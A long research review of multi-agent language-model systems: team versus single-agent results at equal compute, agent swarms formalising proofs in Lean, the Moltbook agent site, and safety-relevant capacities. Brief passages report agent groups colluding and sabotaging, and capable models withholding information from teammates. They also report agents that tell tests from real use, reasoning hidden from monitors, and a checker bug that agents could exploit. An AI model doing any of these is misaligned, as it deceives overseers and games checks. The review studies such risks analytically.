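The study's best-known result is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. In the regression behind this result, the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations above the average. The effect turns negative when P exceeds 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. The proposed explanation is that a strong agent leaves little to improve, while exchanging messages takes as many resources as before.

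The data don't fix the threshold at 45%, because the 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yang and Shi (2026) point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* that the 0.236 also loses its significance after a correction for the fact that all 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks. The only finding that remains significant is that, as expected, a system scores higher on tasks where one agent scores higher. The threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, but each combination was tested on 20 tasks, with an uncertainty of about 20 points.

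The full regression has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in scores it was not fitted to. A version using only the AI model's general intelligence score, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so the coordination measurements added very little. The full regression is better at choosing between architectures, picking the best one for 87% of unseen configurations on familiar benchmarks. It does not predict success rates well on a new benchmark.

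Kim and colleagues called the threshold a "practical selection rule" and not a universal principle when *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). That description is fair, and the contrast between financial analysis and planning is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the regression.

On web research, Kim and colleagues compared teams that had a strong orchestrator and weak workers with teams that had a weak orchestrator and strong workers. The teams with strong workers did better for all three developers' models. This counts against the view that the orchestrator supplies most of a network's ability and the other agents are merely its tools, at least on a task where coordinating means little more than handing out searches and comparing the results. The orchestrator would have to do much more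 to decide what a company's strategy report should contain.

### Separating teamwork from extra computing

Teams often look better than they are because researchers compare them with one agent answering once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, splits the difference into two parts. Let T be the team's accuracy and S the accuracy of one agent answering once. Let V be the best accuracy that the same model could reach on the team's budget without any communication, for instance by answering many times and voting. Then:

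T − S = (T − V) + (V − S)

V − S is what the extra computing buys, and T − V is what the communication buys.

In a 2025 experiment by Choi and colleagues, five agents did better on average by voting on their first answers than by debating. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, one agent answering once was right 67.0% of the time, five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time, and a majority vote on the five agents' answers before debating was right 74.7% of the time. The vote also used less computing than the debate.

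Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies, comparing teams of agents with baselines that voted over several samples or had matching resources. On average, teams scored 4.2 points below these baselines, and they did no better in 74% of the comparisons. Teams had beaten a single answer in 123 cases, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared when the baseline was a vote. The average is probably a poor guide to the field as a whole, since six of the nine studies were sceptical audits.

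Discussion can lower accuracy when agents persuade each other of wrong answers. Suppose that in each round 30% of the agents who are wrong switch to the right answer, and 20% of those who are right switch to a wrong one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that the share of right answers then moves towards 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 60%, whatever it was at the start, so discussion helps a group that starts at 40% and hurts one that starts at 75%. This may explain a threshold like Kim and colleagues', although the level would differ from task to task. In a test with a small open model, debates ended with all the agents agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five answers given separately.

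Bertalanič and Fortuna used a placebo to test whether agents learn anything from each other's messages. Some agents read their peers' real answers, some reread only their own, and some read answers to unrelated questions. Revising an answer improved accuracy by up to 18 points, but reading peers' real answers added at most three points over rereading one's own. In groups of identical models, most of the benefit of "debate" therefore seems to come from a second try.

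Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain that an agent's message can't contain more information about the right answer than the material the agent read to write it. This is the data processing inequality from information theory. A single agent that has read everything and uses it perfectly must therefore do at least as well as one that reads another agent's summary.

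Tran and Kiela gave a single agent and five team designs the same number of reasoning tokens to answer questions that require several linked facts. The single agent was the best or statistically tied for best at every budget except 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. At 500 tokens it averaged 39.0%, and debate, the best team design, averaged 38.0%. But the guarantee for a single agent holds only if it uses what it has read perfectly, and real models overlook things in long texts. Tran and Kiela therefore expect teams to become competitive when the material is long or full of distractions.

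### Where a team beats the same budget

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi says communication can help when the agents hold different information, when they run on models that make different mistakes, or when an outside check can separate right answers from wrong ones.

Agents can fail to use information that is spread among them. In another test with the same small model, five agents debated four-choice questions, each having seen only part of the evidence. They were right 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from random guessing, while a single agent that saw all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time. Every agent mentioned all the facts that it alone knew in only 6% of cases. Larger models should do better, but any network whose advantage would come from combining private records could have the same problem.

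The evidence that mixing different models helps is weak. Bertalanič and Fortuna's mixed groups gave more varied answers. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi paired two small models from different developers, their errors became less alike, but voting improved by only 0.3 points. A weaker model can make different mistakes simply by making more of them. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research and found no sign that mixing models avoids the limits of a team.

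The strongest results come from tasks that can be checked automatically. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 12 long problems, such as speeding up code for graphics chips, where a program scores every attempt and only the best one counts. The main model was Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model. They compared 100 agents working separately, ten teams of ten that shared notes on a forum, and one team of 100, with each agent working for 12 hours.

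Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and beat a single large team on all four tasks where one was tested. In a task on classifying the nodes of a network, one agent scored 52.1 on average (standard deviation 11.8) and one team of ten scored 79.0 (standard deviation 8.5). If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 agents should typically score about 82, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten teams about 92, which is 1.5 above. The measured gap was somewhat larger. A single large team produces only one result, so it can't benefit from picking the luckiest of several. Its score also fell on all four tasks between 64 and 100 agents.

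In Wang and colleagues' tests, communication did help at equal cost, because the forum let agents build on each other's discoveries. Adding a manager to assign the work made the teams perform worse, whereas Kim and colleagues' coordinator had often improved on independent agents. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues' scoring program already checked the work, so a manager added only overhead. The method depends on that program to identify which of the ten teams did best.

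#### Fresh starts and well-chosen divisions

A team may also outperform a single agent because each member starts with an empty conversation. An agent that has worked for hours has a long record of its own attempts and tends to keep making small changes to the same code. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares the performance lost in a long conversation with the performance lost in handing work to a new agent that gets only a summary. Splitting the job helps when the first loss is larger. In a task that involved reconciling financial ledgers, the researchers measured the two losses separately and correctly predicted that a chain of agents taking five steps each would beat one agent at every length they tested.

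A person often decides how the agents divide the work. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* contrasts two earlier findings. Repeated sampling from one model beat six automatically designed teams in almost every case, often at less than a tenth of the cost. But on a task with a lot to keep track of, a division of labour designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. Because an expert designed the division, this large gain is poor evidence that a crowd of agents would organise themselves that way.

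Better software for sharing work also helps. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes agents that read and write in a common workspace. On software repairs, four of these agents matched the 80% success rate of eight separate agents while using about half the tokens. Some of this advantage was already present with one agent, so that part came from the software rather than teamwork. Performance on these repairs levelled off after eight agents.

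### Why larger groups stop improving

Liu and colleagues analyse what happens when agents report upwards through many layers, which are necessary because no single agent can read thousands of messages. In their model, small groups vote, and each group's decision becomes a vote in the next layer. Suppose each group has three members, each member is right 55% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. If 5% of votes flip when communicated, the majority is right 56.3% of the time, and the next layer improves on that. If 20% flip, the majority is right only 54.2% of the time, and every further layer brings accuracy closer to 50%. Adding layers starts to reduce accuracy when about 14% of votes flip.

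This sharp change is the "phase transition" in the title. But a tree that improves with size may still be a poor use of the budget. In the example with 5% of votes flipped, tripling the number of agents multiplies their small advantage over a coin toss by about 1.26. The tree is the better choice only if giving one agent three times as much computing would increase its advantage by less than that. Liu and colleagues tested the theory in simulations that followed its assumptions, not on language models. It therefore explains how a group can collapse, but not at what point real groups do.

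Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, partly because everyone has to keep everyone else informed. Eight people form 28 pairs who must communicate, and 32 people form 496. Wu, Liang and Hu looked for the same effect in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) by having between 1 and 32 agents build eight web applications. Tokens used per agent fell until there were about eight agents, then rose, while total token use rose throughout.

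Tokens per agent fall whenever a job is split among more agents, and that part of the study did not measure whether larger teams produced better applications, so it does not show that eight is the best team size. Wu and colleagues measured quality only for a fixed design with specialist roles and a coordinator. Its applications were 85.7% complete on average, compared with 82.0% for the coding agent Claude Code. It used about the same number of tokens as Claude Code and took a third more time.

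The type of task matters more than the number of agents. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) finds that extra agents tend to help when the parts of a task are loosely linked, but a single agent often does better when they are tightly linked. The parts of a programming task are often tightly linked, since a change to one file can break another. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone.

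### Whether stronger models change the result

Coding tools such as OpenAI's Codex let an agent start subagents and give them parts of its job. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, tested three generations of one model family, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. The agents had to build whole programs without seeing the tests used to grade them. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of tests passed by about one to five percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. For the same money, a single agent did as well or better.

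The subagents helped more on hard tasks, and Lyu and colleagues traced much of the gain to checking. One task was to rebuild a database tool, with a working copy available for comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol alone stopped when its own checks passed, although its program passed only 47% of the hidden tests. With subagents it reached 77%. But a single agent reached 75% at a fraction of the cost when Lyu and colleagues added a short instruction to study the working copy thoroughly first. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88% alone without that instruction, and subagents added only two percentage points. The older model had needed subagents partly because it stopped too early, and its successor works longer alone.

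Teams kept some of their advantage in runs of up to 20 hours of agent time. On three hard tasks, they usually overtook a single agent late in the run at equal cost, unless their code broke. Teams divided the program into more files with shorter functions, and their advantage was clearest where the single agent had put nearly everything in one file. Periodically restarting a single agent also sped up its early progress. In principle, one agent can learn both to divide its code this way and to restart periodically.

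Kim and colleagues' threshold implies that weak agents should still gain from a team. Yang and Shi tested this in about 7,950 simulated customer service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Their team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database and an adviser on company policy. In the 13 valid combinations of model and company, the team did worse than one agent in 12 and tied in the other. It did worse by 13 and 22 points in the two cases where the threshold implied a gain. Without a limit on tokens, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

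The team's orchestrator was never given the descriptions of the tools it was directing, and about three quarters of its orders to change a record did not go through exactly as written. Yang and Shi disclose these handicaps, and a better team might have lost by less. The results still show that teamwork doesn't always help, even when a single agent is weak.

Stronger models also vary in how well they manage subagents. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) asked agents to run a model-serving business on rented chips and measured their income per chip-hour. When the rules merely allowed subagents, neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor GPT-6.1 Sol started any. When the rules required them, Opus's income rose from $7.31 to $10.32, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from $9.70 to $2.09. Working alone, GPT-6.1 Sol had earned its higher income by rebuilding the serving software. With subagents, it assigned them small repairs and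 followed one's advice not to rebuild the software. These are single runs, so luck may account for part of the difference.

Greater ability also does not make agents more willing to help each other. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight language models that had instructions to maximise the group's revenue and lost nothing by sharing information. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing largely fixed this, and explicit rules for communication helped the models that had tried to cooperate and failed.

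When computing is equal, adding agents mainly provides more attempts, fresh starts and shorter waits on work that divides cleanly. More attempts help when a program can pick out the best one, but help much less when the agents must choose by discussion. Better models reduce the benefit of adding agents on any given task, but they also bring harder tasks within reach. Wang and colleagues found that with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams added little on tasks that were easy for the model and a lot on those that were still hard.

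The clearest case of a group doing what its members could not is in Wang and colleagues' experiment, where agents had to write a mathematical proof that a computer can check. The best of 100 separate Qwen agents scored 19.0 out of 100, and the best team of ten scored 54.8. A single agent running a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, beat a typical Qwen team on the same task, but eight Qwen teams costing the same as five such agents came out slightly ahead, 52.0 to 47.9. A group of weaker agents can therefore compete with a better model on price, but here the group only gained an ability that a better model already had alone. None of these experiments tested whether one team could handle the wide range of tasks that general intelligence requires.

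## What large groups of agents have done

The largest team in those controlled tests had 100 agents. In autumn 2026, AI companies set groups of up to 10,000 agents to work on single mathematical problems. These groups achieved far more than the test teams, but the companies were trying to solve the problems and ran no control groups.

### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether these equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions to reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that they do, provided a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the method. OpenAI began on 1 September with an unreleased model, stronger than GPT-6 Astra and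 still in training. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the web and send messages to other agents in their group.

People divided the work at the top level, asking some groups of agents to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to disprove it. They also set easier problems, including one about fluids with no viscosity (the internal friction that smooths out motion), which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the new result. They switched the agents to a newer version of the model during the run, and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof, about 10,000 agents, had this help and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

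GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Quanta Magazine reported that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 of them worked throughout, each wrote an average of 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages, or about three an hour, so they did most of their thinking separately. At $40 per million tokens, Anthropic's price for Fable 5.2, that much text would cost $5.2 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

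Credit is in dispute because rumours about unpublished work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge prompted OpenAI's effort. OpenAI says it never saw the work but cannot rule out that anonymised data from the mathematicians' use of its products helped to train its models.

OpenAI did not report a comparison with a single agent given the same computing, which would have needed about 100 years at the same speed. A practical comparison would use 10,000 agents that cannot send messages, or 100 separate teams of 100. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ten small teams usually beat one large one. The viscosity-free problem took at most 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes, so a group of 100 was enough for a major result. It is unclear how much of the rest of the achievement came from having more agents, from the newer model or from people's decision to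 start with an easier problem.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, in 129 pages written for specialists, who can fill in obvious steps themselves. The proof-checking program Lean can't, so somebody had to write out every step, including much of the earlier mathematics Wiles relied on.

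Anthropic published the first complete Lean version in September 2026. Dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of code in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens. Their first attempts failed because they lost track of the project's state and stopped cooperating effectively. Anthropic then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng and collaborators at Columbia University designed. The platform splits a large theorem into small "missions" and records how they depend on each other, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026).

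Suppose theorem T follows from A and B, and B follows from C. Prove2Me lists A and C as ready to prove, so two agents can start at once. B becomes ready when Lean accepts the proof of C, and T becomes ready when A and B are both proved. Each statement is in a separate file from its proof, so an agent working on B can use C without reading how another agent proved it. A description in ordinary language lets agents search for existing results.

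Anthropic reports that people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents wrote the intermediate statements and checked each other's, while people occasionally commented on priorities or encouraged them. But people had also built Prove2Me, and the agents had failed without it.

The second run is more relevant to networks because its agents had to organise themselves. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) describes how Anthropic gave 1,000 agents 60 statements to prove: the theorem and 59 milestones. Each agent had its own virtual machine without internet access. The agents shared a database and a store of finished code, where an automatic grader checked each proof. One agent led the other 999, and Anthropic told it to split up the work but did not say how. Nobody steered the run, although the software sent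 the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining.

*Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), a Russian news report, follows what the agents did:

- In the first ten minutes, the lead created five database tables for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. It then assigned 16 or 17 helpers to each statement.
- After about 27 minutes, the team had proved three statements. The helpers judged 47 others too hard for the time allowed, so the lead postponed those and put nearly everyone on the remaining ten. The team proved all ten in about 70 minutes.
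- When the team returned to the harder statements, helpers increasingly created subtasks and took them without waiting for the lead.
- The Langlands–Tunnell theorem, a deep result on which Wiles's proof rests, held out longest. One agent had put the chance of finishing it below 1%. The lead sent about 750 helpers, who split it into a tree of 2,418 subtasks up to ten levels deep and proved it in the 29th hour.

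Lean confirmed the whole proof 18 minutes later, 28.7 hours after the start. The team used a third as many tokens as the first team, and its proof was a seventh as long.

The faster time can't be credited to the larger team, because the second team also ran on a newer model and started with definitions, a list of milestones and 47 proved lemmas (minor results used to prove larger ones) from the first run. Anthropic did not report what a single agent would do with the same two billion tokens. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi lists a score on formalising Fermat's Last Theorem that rose from 21% to 35% at the largest team size, but that compares two models, not two team sizes. A single agent would still have been slower, since 1,000 agents working for 28.7 hours add up to more than three years of work.

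The lead's tables were a simpler version of Prove2Me. In September the agents needed an organisation that people had designed, but in November a newer model designed its own from ordinary tools. That is the best evidence so far that a group of agents can organise itself. The lead still drew up the organisation, in ten minutes before most of the work began, and helpers adapted it later.

### Finite groups and an operating system

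In October 2026 the startup Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, that dozens of agents directed by its staff had taken 24 days to produce a computer-checked proof of the theorem that lists all finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of every finite system of symmetries, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. Scientific American (2015) put the original proof at 10,000 to 15,000 pages, in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. Formalizing the proof exposed errors in the published articles, most of them minor.

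Axiom's staff have explained how agents divided up a similar job, the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra and geometry that runs to about 7,654 pages. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company imposed a loose hierarchy, within which agents found their own tasks and worked in parallel. At first, one of Axiom's Lean experts taught the agents what good formal mathematics looks like. Definitions needed particular care because if two agents defined the same object slightly differently, Lean could accept the work of both, but neither could use the other's theorems.

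As with the other two projects, Axiom does not seem to have published a comparison with one agent on the same budget.

Large teams of agents have also built software. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days. The system boots on a laptop and has windows, a login screen, and drivers for the disk, keyboard and network. Booting is a much weaker check than Lean's, because a system can boot and still lose a user's files.

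### Why checkable answers suit large teams

A mathematical proof can be extremely hard to find but easy for a program to check, so a team of agents can make thousands of attempts and easily discard the bad ones. If each attempt at a lemma has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one proof. The real chance is lower because copies of one model tend to fail in the same ways. The team doesn't need to vote, since the program can confirm a correct proof even if the other 299 agents think it is wrong.

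Checking also stops mistakes from spreading. Suppose agents working on the Langlands–Tunnell theorem had a 99% chance of completing each subtask correctly. Without a checker, the chance that all 2,418 subtasks were right would have been about one in 36 billion. With one, about 24 subtasks would have failed the check, and agents would have tried those again.

A third advantage is that a Lean statement is exact, so an agent can rely on a stranger's theorem without reading the proof or trusting the author. It has no such guarantee when a colleague sends it a market analysis.

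Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement it is given. If an agent has mistranslated the theorem into Lean, a valid proof will establish the wrong statement. For its first Fermat proof, Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Lean's main public library.

The checker can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates a bug, present in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, that let a few-line bogus proof pass as correct. Lean's developers have since fixed it. The bug doesn't mean the long proofs are false, but thousands of agents searching for anything the checker will accept are more likely than one mathematician to stumble on such a bug.

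Few other tasks have a checker as good as Lean, so the success of large teams of agents in mathematics is weak evidence that they could do the range of work that general intelligence requires.

### Groups that nobody directs

All these teams had someone to set the goal, but agents with different owners who meet on the open internet do not. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) concludes that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with clear requests and clear results. They struggle when they must deal with each other as lasting equals with their own goals and no hierarchy. Anthropic's experiments with groups of Claude agents produced coordination failures, collusion and sabotage.

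The largest public example is Moltbook, a discussion site that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened in January 2026. Only AI agents are supposed to post there, while people watch. Within days it had about 1.5 million registered agents, and press reports described them founding a religion and declaring hostility to humanity. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned those agents, an average of roughly 88 each.

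*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (David Holtz, 2026) covers the site's first three and a half days, when about 6,000 agents wrote some 115,000 comments. Of these comments, 93.5% received no reply. About a third of all messages were exact copies of templates that had spread across the site. Such shallow exchanges give agents little chance to solve a problem together. If each reply also had a 6.5% chance of getting a reply, only about one comment in 3,600 would lead to a chain of three replies.

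Norms and shared memory did not develop much either. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Ming Li, Xirui Li and Tianyi Zhou, 2026) tracked how the agents' language changed over time. The site's average content stabilized quickly, but individual agents hardly changed in response to the agents they interacted with, and no agent kept its influence for long. Old posts stayed on the site, but the agents did not treat them as a common past. The paper attributes the lack of stable leaders and common reference points to this absence of shared social memory.

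People were behind much of the Moltbook activity that had looked most striking. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a scaffold that wakes an agent at regular intervals. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) used this schedule to look for human intervention. An agent should post at fairly even intervals if left to itself, but irregularly if its owner keeps prompting it. Li measured irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 4 hours give 0, while gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 9 and 3 hours give about 1.2.

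Ning Li traced six of the site's viral episodes back to their sources. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Three began with accounts whose irregular timing suggested human prompting, the evidence for one was mixed, and two had too few posts to judge. Four accounts, apparently automated and working together, wrote about a third of all the comments. Timing is indirect evidence, since a busy agent may also post irregularly. The method also probably understates human influence, because even an agent that posted regularly was following a personality and instructions that its owner had written.

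Agents have sometimes coordinated over the open internet without being told to. In mid-2026, for example, agents being tested used a public wiki as a shared message board.

### What the internet supplies

The proof teams and Moltbook differed in four ways that could explain their results.

| | Proof teams | Moltbook | Does the internet supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared goal | A theorem that people chose | None beyond posting | No |
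| Checking | Lean | Replies and votes from other agents | No, except where someone runs a checker online |
| Persistent memory | A graph or database of tasks, and a store of accepted proofs | Old posts, which agents seldom built on | Storage, but not an organised record |
| Common model | One developer's models | Whichever model each owner chose | Access to models that companies have trained |

The common model is probably the least important of the four, though it does make coordination easier. Anthropic chose an SQL database partly because Claude already knew how to use one, so nobody had to teach 1,000 agents a new system. But many Moltbook agents must also have shared a model, since there are far fewer good models than agents, and they still didn't work as a team. Moltbook also kept its posts, so memory alone isn't enough either. A record helps when agents can see from it what remains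 to be done, and that requires a goal.

The proof teams hardly used the internet. Anthropic's 1,000 agents had no access to it, and OpenAI's read a stored copy. Their models had trained on text from the internet, but the companies set up private links between the agents for the job.

A network of strangers could have the same advantages if somebody added the goal and the checker. Prove2Me, an open platform where people and agents can work on the same theorem, comes close. In a small experiment, Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The agents cooperated only through the platform and finished in three days. Contributors don't have to know or trust each other, because Lean rejects invalid proofs whoever submits them. An open network of agents could plausibly grow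 this way in mathematics, and perhaps in software, but nobody has built the checker it would need for most other intellectual work.

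## Whether size or connection supplies the capacities that matter for safety

People chose every theorem that the proof teams of autumn 2026 worked on, and a checking program told the agents when they had finished. How dangerous a general system would be depends a good deal on how well it manages without such help. Safety researchers watch six capacities in particular:

- Pursuing a goal consistently. An agent that keeps the same aim through every setback is useful, but hard to stop if the aim is a bad one.
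- Working over long periods. The longer an agent works without a person looking in, the more damage it can do before anybody notices.
- Knowing its own situation. A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only in the test.
- Learning after release. Developers test a model before they release it, and their results may not hold for whatever it becomes later.
- Improving AI. If each model helps to build the next, developers have less time to check each one.
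- Reasoning without showing it. Developers read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, which works only if the reasoning is there to read.

Pretraining, reinforcement learning, scaffolds and connections to other agents could each contribute to these capacities. An unplanned network would add only the connections, because developers would already have trained its members and written their scaffolds.

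### Pursuing a goal consistently

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving a life. They then tried to give each outcome a number so that the model usually picked the outcome with the higher number. No such numbers exist if a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The numbers matched the choices of more capable models more closely, which the researchers took as a sign that coherent values form as models improve.

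A model may have consistent preferences and still do little to act on them. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, by Everitt and colleagues (2025), defines goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use the abilities it has. The researchers measured those abilities on small subtasks, then predicted how well the model would do on a larger task if it used them fully. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from blocks of unknown height. Acting at random would give a tower of 8 units, and full use of its measured abilities should give 20. If it builds a tower of 14, it scores 0.5, because 14 is halfway between 8 and 20. Most of the models they tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, fell short of full goal-directedness.

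*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines how models fail. The researchers ran a model repeatedly on the same task and split its average squared error into bias, the part that stays the same across runs, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. The paper calls the share of error due to variance the model's incoherence.

| Agent | Chairs ordered | Squared bias | Variance | Incoherence |
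|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 every time | 900 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 70 or 130, equally often | 0 | 900 | 100% |
| C | 100 or 140, equally often | 400 | 400 | 50% |

Agent A behaves as though it wanted 130 chairs, while Agent B's behavior is incoherent, meaning that it is erratic and serves no such aim. In every task and frontier model that Hägele and colleagues measured, failures became more incoherent as the model spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, and they concluded that scale alone is unlikely to remove incoherence.

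Hägele and colleagues' result seems to contradict that of Mazeika and colleagues, but part of the conflict comes from the measures. A model has little chance to wander when answering a short question about its preferences, and many chances during a long task. Incoherence is also measured as variance's share of total error, so it can rise even as a model becomes more reliable. If a larger model cuts squared bias from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, its incoherence rises from 20% to 50%. The two results still suggest different dangers from future models. If the preferences a model states in short answers carry over into long tasks, a very capable model with a bad aim would pursue it steadily. On Hägele and colleagues' evidence, it would be more likely to cause something like an industrial accident. Their result bears more directly on the danger, because a harmful plan would take many steps,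 but they measured errors on tasks that people had set, and those errors may tell us little about a model's own aims.

Weak ability can also look like weak motivation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may fail repeatedly because the task is too hard for it. The agent in that study coped with changes to the task that didn't affect its difficulty, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals could distract it. The researchers also searched the agent's internal activations for information about the goal, a check that doesn't depend on whether it succeeds.

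Connection could make a group more consistent than its members. If ten copies of agent C ordered the average of their separate figures, the variance would fall from 400 to 40 while the squared bias stayed at 400. Incoherence would drop from 50% to 9%, and the group would reliably order about 120 chairs. So a group that averages or votes can turn its members' shared bias into something like a steady goal. But somebody has to give the copies the same task and combine their answers, and nobody does this for agents on the open internet.

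### Working over long periods

The usual measure is the time horizon. METR gives agents software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long skilled people it pays take to do most of them. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success on a task from the time a person needs. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. On a typical curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours might succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

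METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that the time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Their success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest.

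METR's time horizons have grown very fast, from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 and four minutes for GPT-4 to three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

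The steady exponential growth in AI time horizons may be partly an artefact of the units. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

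A more basic complaint, made by Witkin in *Against the METR graph*, is that the tasks are contrived and that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, since the same tasks separate models that write a few lines of code from models that can finish a day's programming. But METR lists automatic scoring and lenient resource limits among the ways its tasks differ from real ones. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that horizons on real research work are much shorter and have grown much more slowly. The 46% success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks of two to four hours fits this, since it implies a 50% horizon of roughly two hours.

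METR's November 2026 update supports the same conclusion. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

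Reinforcement learning seems to account for much of the growth. OpenAI's o1 had the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, but METR put its horizon at about 40 minutes and GPT-4o's at less than ten, a gap that pretraining can't explain. *METR Time Horizons* (early 2026) estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and tied the faster pace to rising spending on reinforcement learning. It expected growth to slow once that spending became a sizeable share of all computing. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the result, which would also explain why judgement lags.

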